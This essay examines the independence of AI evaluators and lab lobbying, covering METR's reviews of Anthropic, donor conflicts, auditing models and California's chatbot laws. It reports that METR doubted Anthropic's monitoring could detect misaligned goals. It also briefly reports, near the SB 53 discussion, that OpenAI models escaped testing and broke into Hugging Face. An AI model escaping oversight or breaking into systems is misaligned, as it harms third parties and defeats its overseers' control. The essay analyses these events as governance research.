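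Control over design alone produced no more than partial independence in any of the 12 projects. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The finding is still a useful warning against assuming that an evaluator who designed a test could also check its results.

An international network of government AI safety institutes carried out three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. In each one, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the network's only African member, began by labelling and analysing responses in Kiswahili. By the last exercise it was writing new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the records, the lead institute ran those tasks. That institute also supplied the scoring tools. The automated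 scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could have spotted the scoring errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring tools.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the three exercises, while Australia ran tests in two. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles.

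A government's name on a joint report therefore does not show that its staff could have caught a mistake by the leading institutes. This matters because the network openly hopes to increase trust. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI, which makes legitimation part of their job. That is reasonable if the systems deserve the trust, but most readers will take ten members' names as ten separate checks, whether or not they are.

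### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, designs its own assessments but depends on Anthropic for the models and internal records. This is closest to what PAAI calls dependent innovation, although METR is far better funded than most of the African projects. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an evaluator can do in that position.

In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

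On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that a model would act on unintended goals when the stakes were high. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

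The review helped Anthropic because an outside organisation agreed that the risk was low, about a week before the company filed to sell shares to the public. It also hurt Anthropic, because the organisation publicly judged that the company could not show its models were safe and revealed that the private evidence looked worse. Many readers will remember only the agreement or only the criticism. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) includes both: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

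The weight the reassuring half deserves depends on how likely the method was to detect a serious risk. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the risk was high, and that the method would detect a high risk 40% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A verdict of "low" would then reduce the chance of a high risk only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. If the method detected 95% of high risks, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. An official who heard "METR agrees that the risk is low" would probably imagine something like the second case, but METR's own doubts suggest that the first is closer.

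METR could have reported only that the evidence was insufficient, without giving a best guess, which would have lent Anthropic less legitimacy. But officials have to decide what to do before better evidence arrives, and an evaluator who has read the confidential material is better placed to guess than they are. The reassurance is also temporary, because METR's reason for it stops applying once the models become more capable.

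The terms of the review did little to protect the reviewers' independence. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. A veto can influence what an evaluator writes even if the company never uses it, but the review was harsh, which suggests that the influence was small here.

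By then, Anthropic had agreed to better terms for later work. On October 15 it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the team had six members, and that Anthropic gave them company hardware and workspace but could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

The results appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

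| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Non-public information |
| What it did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Could METR disclose that? | It disclosed that there were no redactions | Yes, and whether its findings depended on them |

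METR gained access but could no longer show its evidence. This is hard to avoid, because the more of a lab's secrets an evaluator sees, the less it can publish. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The forum's letter would probably allow many of them, because it permits redactions that protect intellectual property. So a lab could meet the letter's conditions while withholding from the public most of the evidence behind a verdict.

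In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on judgements of this sort. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the standards existed, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Other researchers can't improve a method if they can't see what it was applied to. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accounting methods are already settled.

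METR is weakest on continuity. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job. Gyges is right on this point, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. It describes its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as not designed to provide robust accountability. But the October review shows that an evaluator can embarrass a lab even without the power to stop it.

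### Donors, friends and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties run through most of the field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for a philanthropic organisation in the movement and now runs Guidelight, an evaluation organisation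 in the forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations from the employees' personal wealth, and none came from the companies themselves.

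Transluce has several safeguards:

- It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits.
- It must disclose paid evaluations, though it had carried out none by November 2026.
- It recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer. The rule covers the interests of spouses and dependants.
- It owns no shares in AI developers.
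- When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses money from the developer, its close competitors and their employees.

These are good rules, and in places stricter than AEF-1's checklist, but they deal mainly with donors who try to interfere. An evaluation that badly damaged Anthropic could reduce Transluce's revenue even if every donor admired the evaluation, because the Anthropic employees who donate to Transluce probably hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares. If the shares lost half their value and these employees halved their giving, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

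The 38% also covers only part of the money tied to AI wealth. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with a fortune and donated a month later would not count, and neither would most charitable foundations with shares in AI companies.

PAAI has a similar gap. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the grant. That makes sense for a Ugandan team with a Hewlett Foundation grant, but less so when an evaluator's next grant depends on people whose wealth rises and falls with the lab it is evaluating.

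Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares in AI companies into charities, and that former lab employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. An owner who moves shares to a charity can't personally profit from them, but the charity still has more to give away when the shares go up. People who have left a lab may also be its harshest critics, and they know better than outsiders where to look for problems.

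The evaluators' main reply was to point Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted the second essay. METR's own test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman accepts the test and thinks the field fails it.

Whether the field fails the reasonable-person test depends on what that person knows. Someone who saw only the map of donors and staff would probably trust METR less, but someone who also read its October review might trust it more, because METR criticised a lab it depended on for future access. The map shows a risk of bias, but nobody has yet compared the findings of evaluators who have these ties with those of evaluators who don't. It also isn't obvious which way the bias would run. A donor who gave up a career at a lab out of fear of AI may want alarming results, and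 so may an employee of a rival lab. Transluce, for example, has evaluated OpenAI's models and receives five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's.

The dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, was about undisclosed funding. The research group Epoch AI released the set in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test. In January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the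 problems, and Epoch said it was keeping some back as a check.

Epoch had let OpenAI, its funder, control the timing of a disclosure that readers needed, but it kept control of its findings. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, well below the announced figure. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI may have used a different version of the model and more computing power for its own test. But OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch from publishing a result that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI.

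### The opposite charge

Some critics on the political right, such as Foundation for Freedom Online, accuse evaluators of wanting too much power over companies. Gyges makes nearly the opposite complaint, that METR can't oversee anything.

Gyges's version describes METR's present position more accurately, because METR can't delay a release, fine a lab or demand a document. The complaint from the right is stronger as a warning about the future. Laws that require audits will create business for evaluators, who have an interest in persuading legislators to pass those laws. If an audit becomes a condition for releasing a model, whoever decides what counts as an unacceptable risk will be making public policy.

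Evaluators who are financially independent of labs could still share one view of what matters. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found evaluators and lab employees moving in the same social circles and thinking alike about AI risk. The danger is a "monoculture" in which evaluators look hard for one kind of harm and miss others. Kalkar and colleagues worry that current bills make this worse by concentrating on catastrophes and a few large developers, when most organisations need to know how a model will behave in their own offices, schools or clinics.

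They suggest that elected legislators should decide which risks justify intervention, and that evaluators should check only whether a system meets the requirements. A separate body would license the evaluators and could withdraw a licence, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. This would answer much of the complaint from the right, though technical judgements about whether a system meets a requirement can be as contentious as the requirement itself. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would instead make evaluators less accountable by protecting them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would encourage frank reports but leave people with little recourse against a careless evaluator.

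In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI over the objection of the United States, which called the panel an overreach. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described it as fully independent. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, so no lab can punish it by withdrawing access. That gives it more continuity than METR has, but much less evidence to work with. The rules about members' interests also don't address who paid for the studies they read, or which studies companies made possible.

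### What auditing can teach

Financial auditors have dealt with most of these problems for longer, with mixed success. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research helped write, recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. Under such a rule, someone who left OpenAI might have to wait two years before evaluating its models, and an evaluator could not take a job at a lab right after evaluating it. This would close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

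Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them have recently worked at a lab, so cooling-off periods would exclude many qualified evaluators. Under a compromise modeled on the rule for heart specialists, former employees could explain how a lab's systems work but take no part in the verdict.

Financial independence is harder to achieve because labs currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and investors trusted ratings that did not reflect the risk.

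Shopping for an evaluator would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one evaluator would find 70% of the time. A lab that hires one evaluator has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it can hire three and publish only the best result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. As with industrial selection, the lab gets a misleading record without misleading any of the evaluators.

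One remedy is for labs to pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several labs founded, should provide the first money. This would loosen the link between a lab and its evaluator, but the labs could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory and an independent administrator to choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. They would also set aside money for repeating tests, which neither the labs nor the original evaluators could block. (Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that might benefit from such a fund.)

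They collected examples of how other industries pay for outside scrutiny:

| Body | Who pays | Can the companies cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US auditors | Listed companies and brokers, through fees required by law | No |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | In part, but separate committees choose and review the research |
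| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Not the money already in the trust, but the board needs more from Meta to continue |

The Health Effects Institute is encouraging because it shows that an industry can help pay for research into its own harms without choosing the researchers. The accounting board partly answers Desai's question about who audits the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so such a board would catch careless work but leave auditors with an incentive to please the client.

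Auditing rules also offer a model for limiting what else an evaluator may sell. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators, so that an evaluator could not find a fault and then charge the lab for fixing it. Under that rule, Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and advising it.

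### What the law and the accord require

Few of these remedies have reached the statute book. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main American measures as of October 2026:

| Measure | Must labs have an outside audit? | What it requires of auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers must have one every year from 2028 | They must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers |
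| California SB 813 | No | To earn an official designation, they must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | No | They must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state can approve up to five for a pilot |

Illinois has the only binding rule here that requires labs to be audited. But the rule doesn't name a body to approve auditors, which seems to leave the choice of auditor largely to the developer. California has a system for approving evaluators, but labs don't have to use it. Combining the two would produce something closer to financial auditing than either state has now.

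Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes the evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, so legitimation becomes a legal advantage. This is a fair reason to take part if the evaluation is demanding, but a lenient evaluation may make it harder for people harmed by the system to win compensation.

The nonbinding White House accord is less demanding. The companies that signed it in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it is meeting this commitment through agreements signed in November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four but points out that the agreements don't give evaluators the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised earlier that month. OpenAI may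 therefore be keeping its commitment to the White House while falling short of Altman's promise. Before it signed, Apollo Research had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

Who can audit AI developers in Illinois will depend largely on how strictly officials interpret "financially independent". If it only means that a developer can't own its auditor, Accenture could probably audit Anthropic while helping other companies adopt Claude. If it also covers donations from a developer's employees, Illinois might reject Transluce as an auditor, even though it received no money from the labs themselves in 2025.

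## When nonprofits and labs ask for rules together

How strictly Illinois officials interpret "financially independent" will depend partly on who lobbies them. Labs and nonprofits both lobby on AI laws and sometimes ask for the same ones. A law that a lab supports may still constrain it, but the lab may also support the law because it can easily comply with it.

Ochigame's essay for The Intercept distinguishes three options: no law, moderate rules that "do not conflict significantly with profits", and restrictions or bans. If the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, as Ochigame predicted, a lab's request for a law means little until we know whether the law would stop the lab from doing something profitable.

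A moderate rule can still be a good one. Seat belt laws saved many lives without banning cars. The prediction that labs will support only rules that don't hurt their profits can also become circular, because a critic can treat a lab's support for any rule as proof that the rule is harmless to it. To avoid this, we have to estimate how much a rule would cost the lab before looking at who supports it.

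### What Amodei proposed

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier of AI development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts. The last column of this table applies Ochigame's scheme to them:

| Proposal | What the law would do | Closest option |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Require one whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and make labs disclose serious incidents | Moderate |
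| Testing and audits | Let the government or licensed outsiders test models and block releases or internal training | Restrictive |
| Embedded evaluators | Put outsiders inside labs with access like an employee's | Moderate |
| Speed limit | Make labs wait before a much more capable model helps improve the next one | Restrictive for a time |
| Capability thresholds | Block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities | Restrictive |

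The assessments and the embedded evaluators fit the prediction well. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has given METR inside access, so a law requiring both would add little to its costs and would make its rivals pay them too.

The power to block training fits the prediction poorly, because an agency with that power could stop Anthropic's next product before it existed. How restrictive the power would be depends on details that an outline leaves open, such as how much evidence the agency would need and how long a block could last. It also depends on whether officials would dare to use the power, since it would be moderate in practice if they never did.

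The effect of the speed limit is easier to estimate. Suppose a lab trains a much better model every six months. With a 90-day wait, it could use its best model to develop the next one only about half the time. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily, it could do so 92% of the time. The law Amodei wants would therefore restrict Anthropic far more than Anthropic restricts itself. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

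But a wait that applies to every lab hurts a lab's competitive position less than one it adopts alone. If Anthropic is two months ahead and every lab waits 90 days, Anthropic is still two months ahead. A company that cares only about profit could therefore support a restriction that it would never impose on itself. Ochigame's scheme doesn't allow for this, because it treats the industry as having a single interest. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which would hold back competitors that an American speed limit doesn't cover.

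However, the speed limit would probably constrain the leading lab most. It would cover only models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a lab that was catching up might not have to wait. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If that was still true in November, Amodei was asking for a rule that could shrink his own company's lead.

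Amodei opposes a general pause, as Ochigame would predict. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. We can infer little about his motives from this opposition, since both a company protecting its profits and a sincere person who accepted those reasons would oppose a pause.

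His request for a power to block training is more informative, because a company protecting its profits has an obvious reason not to make it, unless it expects lawmakers to ignore the request. A lab gives up nothing by supporting a law that can't pass, and may improve its reputation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first call for a slowdown. A better test will come if a bill containing this power nears a vote and someone offers an amendment to remove it. If Anthropic opposes the amendment, the prediction will have failed in an important case.

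That first call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was easier to dismiss. It compared METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors can influence banks only because serious government penalties back them up. He also observed that Amodei was worried about the race, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead in November. The November proposals partly meet the first objection, since Amodei now says that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", but they don't address the second.

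Other labs made less specific statements the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. This would be restrictive if a government enforced it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, a principle that fits any of the three options. Mustafa Suleyman, who in 2016 presented the Partnership on AI as a forum for discussion and now runs AI at Microsoft, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

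### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, his reasoning is that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly labs that sell a single family of models. Sacks said such rules wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

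A fixed compliance cost does burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion and 40% for a startup that earns $50 million. But Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most of the startups Sacks has in mind would pay nothing. A company that caught up with the leading labs would have to comply, but by then it would be spending so much on training that an audit would be a minor expense.

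Sacks has a stronger argument about how the law might expand. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have also long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Legislators who took that worry seriously could lower the threshold later, and small companies would then face rules designed for large ones. That risk is a good reason to set the threshold carefully, but it doesn't show that the big labs would set it to suit themselves.

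Capture in the usual sense also requires a regulator, and no regulator for the labs exists yet. Sacks is in effect accusing Amodei of seeking a favourable law, which Stigler said industries normally do. Amodei wrote in his September essay that arguing for regulation has brought Anthropic accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's remedy suits the problem better than Sacks's. If companies have too much influence over a rule, someone else can write it, whereas no rule would leave the companies with all the influence they have now.

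Asking for regulation may be hurting labs' reputations in Washington, although critics of joint advocacy usually assume that it makes a lab look responsible. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability". A chief executive who warns that the company's product could escape human control may impress some voters and investors while annoying the officials who would have to act. These appeals could therefore fail to win either regulation or good publicity.

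### The employees' letter and the accord

The labs' employees made a public appeal before their chief executives did. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

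The statement says AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

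The signatories ask for the means to slow down but don't ask anyone to use them. This request fits none of Ochigame's options, though it would make a restrictive rule easier to write. Governments can hardly enforce a limit on the pace of AI development if they can't tell how fast a lab is developing it. The request is also mild enough for senior managers to sign without changing anything at work.

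Ochigame mentions that in 2018 thousands of technology workers organised protests and signed petitions against particular contracts, including Google's work for the Pentagon and Microsoft's for the US immigration service. Those workers asked their employers to give up revenue, while the 2026 signatories asked their government to solve a problem that their employers share. If the signatories are right that no company can safely slow down alone, theirs is the more sensible request, but it puts less pressure on the labs.

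The government's main response so far has been a voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed on September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

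The accord is a clear example of Ochigame's first option. Ochigame's essay also describes a stricter idea from 2018, when the investor David Siegel suggested to Joichi Ito that search and social media companies set up a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Ito answered that he had concerns about self-regulation. But FINRA can fine or expel brokers, under the supervision of a government agency, while a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty.

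One open purpose of the accord was to build legitimacy. At the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord also helps the administration's reputation, because a president who doesn't want a law can point to the accord when voters ask what he has done about AI.

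In September 2026 several labs were publicly asking for a slower pace, and the White House offered self-policing. This complicates the critics' account, in which labs reassure officials who would otherwise regulate them. If a law had little chance anyway, the accord can't have reduced that chance by much, but its effect could be larger from now on. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. If it does, the accord could become a first draft of a law; otherwise, officials could cite it for years as a reason not to pass one.

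### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

The best-documented recent campaign by a lab and a nonprofit concerned children and chatbots in California. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about media and technology, had sponsored AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have required companies to ensure companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, founder Jim Steyer said Newsom had been "under tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby".

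Common Sense then planned a California ballot measure, and OpenAI prepared a rival one. Under the terms of both, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version mostly restated existing law, while the Common Sense version would have added a ban on some AI systems for children. OpenAI's measure therefore looked a lot like a way to defeat a restrictive rule with a moderate one.

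On January 9, 2026, the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. Companies would have to use technology to estimate users' ages, prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance, and give parents control over how their children used AI. The measure would also ban advertising aimed at children. But according to MEXC, the merged measure dropped a clause that would have let families sue major AI companies whose chatbots caused harm. Steyer said they had decided to work together "rather than confusing the voters" with competing measures.

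LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to legislators criticizing the measure. It came from two groups that had sponsored other AI laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California. The measure protected children only from "severe harms". The groups said this left out mental and emotional distress and would in effect shield companies from liability for it. If voters approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it. John Bennett, CITED's director, said this would make it hard to respond to new dangers as the technology changed.

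Bennett also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates it had been lobbying with for stronger laws. He found the tactics puzzling, because advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain down.

Common Sense didn't directly answer the letter. According to LAist, it said instead that the measure would do more than any other American law to keep young people safe from AI, whether voters or legislators approved it. Steyer had earlier defended the partnership as strategy, saying he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children and parents. He and OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said they might withdraw the measure if legislators acted quickly.

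That is roughly what happened. Common Sense met the opposing groups in February, and the sponsors put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The coalition then asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports that neither its outreach nor its public materials disclosed that OpenAI was its main funder. The leader of one nonprofit, quoted by Gizmodo, described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". Gizmodo added that Altman also heads a company that sells age verification, which the policies would require.

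This is a stronger case of borrowed credibility than the Partnership on AI. The nonprofits that joined the Partnership knew which companies had founded it, but groups that endorsed the coalition without knowing about OpenAI had no chance to decide whether to lend OpenAI their credibility.

In March, a wider alliance signed a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said the measure was "designed to protect OpenAI, not children". By then at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT.

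The legislature passed a different text, SB 1119, on August 31. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill the week before. Newsom signed it on September 10. Californians call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

| | Ballot measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
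| Who negotiated it | Common Sense and OpenAI | Three legislators, with OpenAI and other companies taking part |
| Liability | Critics said it would shield companies from claims over children's mental health | Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against such harm |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | An ordinary majority |
| OpenAI's position | Co-sponsor | Supporter |

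The law also limits how long minors can use chatbots, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. So the partnership didn't prevent California from enacting a stronger law than the one it had proposed.

It is harder to say whether working with OpenAI helped. Steyer can argue that a lab that had sponsored one child safety measure would find it hard to oppose the next, and OpenAI did support the law. His critics can reply that he gave up families' right to sue, and that legislators had to restore liability under pressure from the groups he had left out. The order of events somewhat favours the critics, since the campaign moved to the legislature after they objected. But the lawsuits and public anger over Raine's death might have produced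 a similar law without Steyer or his critics.

Adam's Law lies between Ochigame's second and third options. It restricts what companies can sell to minors but barely affects their business with adults. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. The exemption is reasonable to a point, but a teenager who lies about their age can still use Claude and would then have less protection.

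### Public positions and political money

OpenAI's support for Adam's Law was a sharp change from 2025, when it argued that separate state laws would cause confusion and cost too much to comply with. Lehane welcomed Congress's attention to a moratorium on state AI laws. Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state AI laws. (A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

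Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 appeal for shared limits, had earlier paid to defeat people who were writing limits into state law. These positions are compatible if he thinks only national or international rules can work. But a national law was much less likely to pass than a state one, so anyone who blocked the state laws was in practice supporting Ochigame's first option.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions. In August 2026, after the bill had become law, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the request followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from testing and broke into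 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident may therefore have done more than years of advocacy to change OpenAI's position, although a company in that situation also badly needs to look responsible.

Anthropic's spending matched its public statements more closely. It endorsed SB 53 shortly before the bill passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But SB 53 mainly required Anthropic to publish the kind of safety framework it already had, so the endorsement is a typical case of supporting the second option. Amodei has since asked for more than SB 53 requires. He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, while the industry usually wants to replace state laws with a weaker national one.

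New York's RAISE Act also changed before it became law. The text that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, which contains no such ban. The rule went from restrictive to mostly moderate, which fits Ochigame's prediction about what happens when an industry has influence. But the industry may not have caused every change, because a governor may also prefer rules that match another large state's.

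American companies generally have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills or subjects they lobby about, but not what they ask for. Official lobbying records therefore may not show whether a lab wanted to strengthen a bill or weaken it.

### Counting capture in the news

News reports reveal some of what official records leave out. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses them to map how AI companies influence regulation. It draws on earlier research and media reports to identify 27 patterns of capture, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, political donations and the "revolving door" between government and company jobs.

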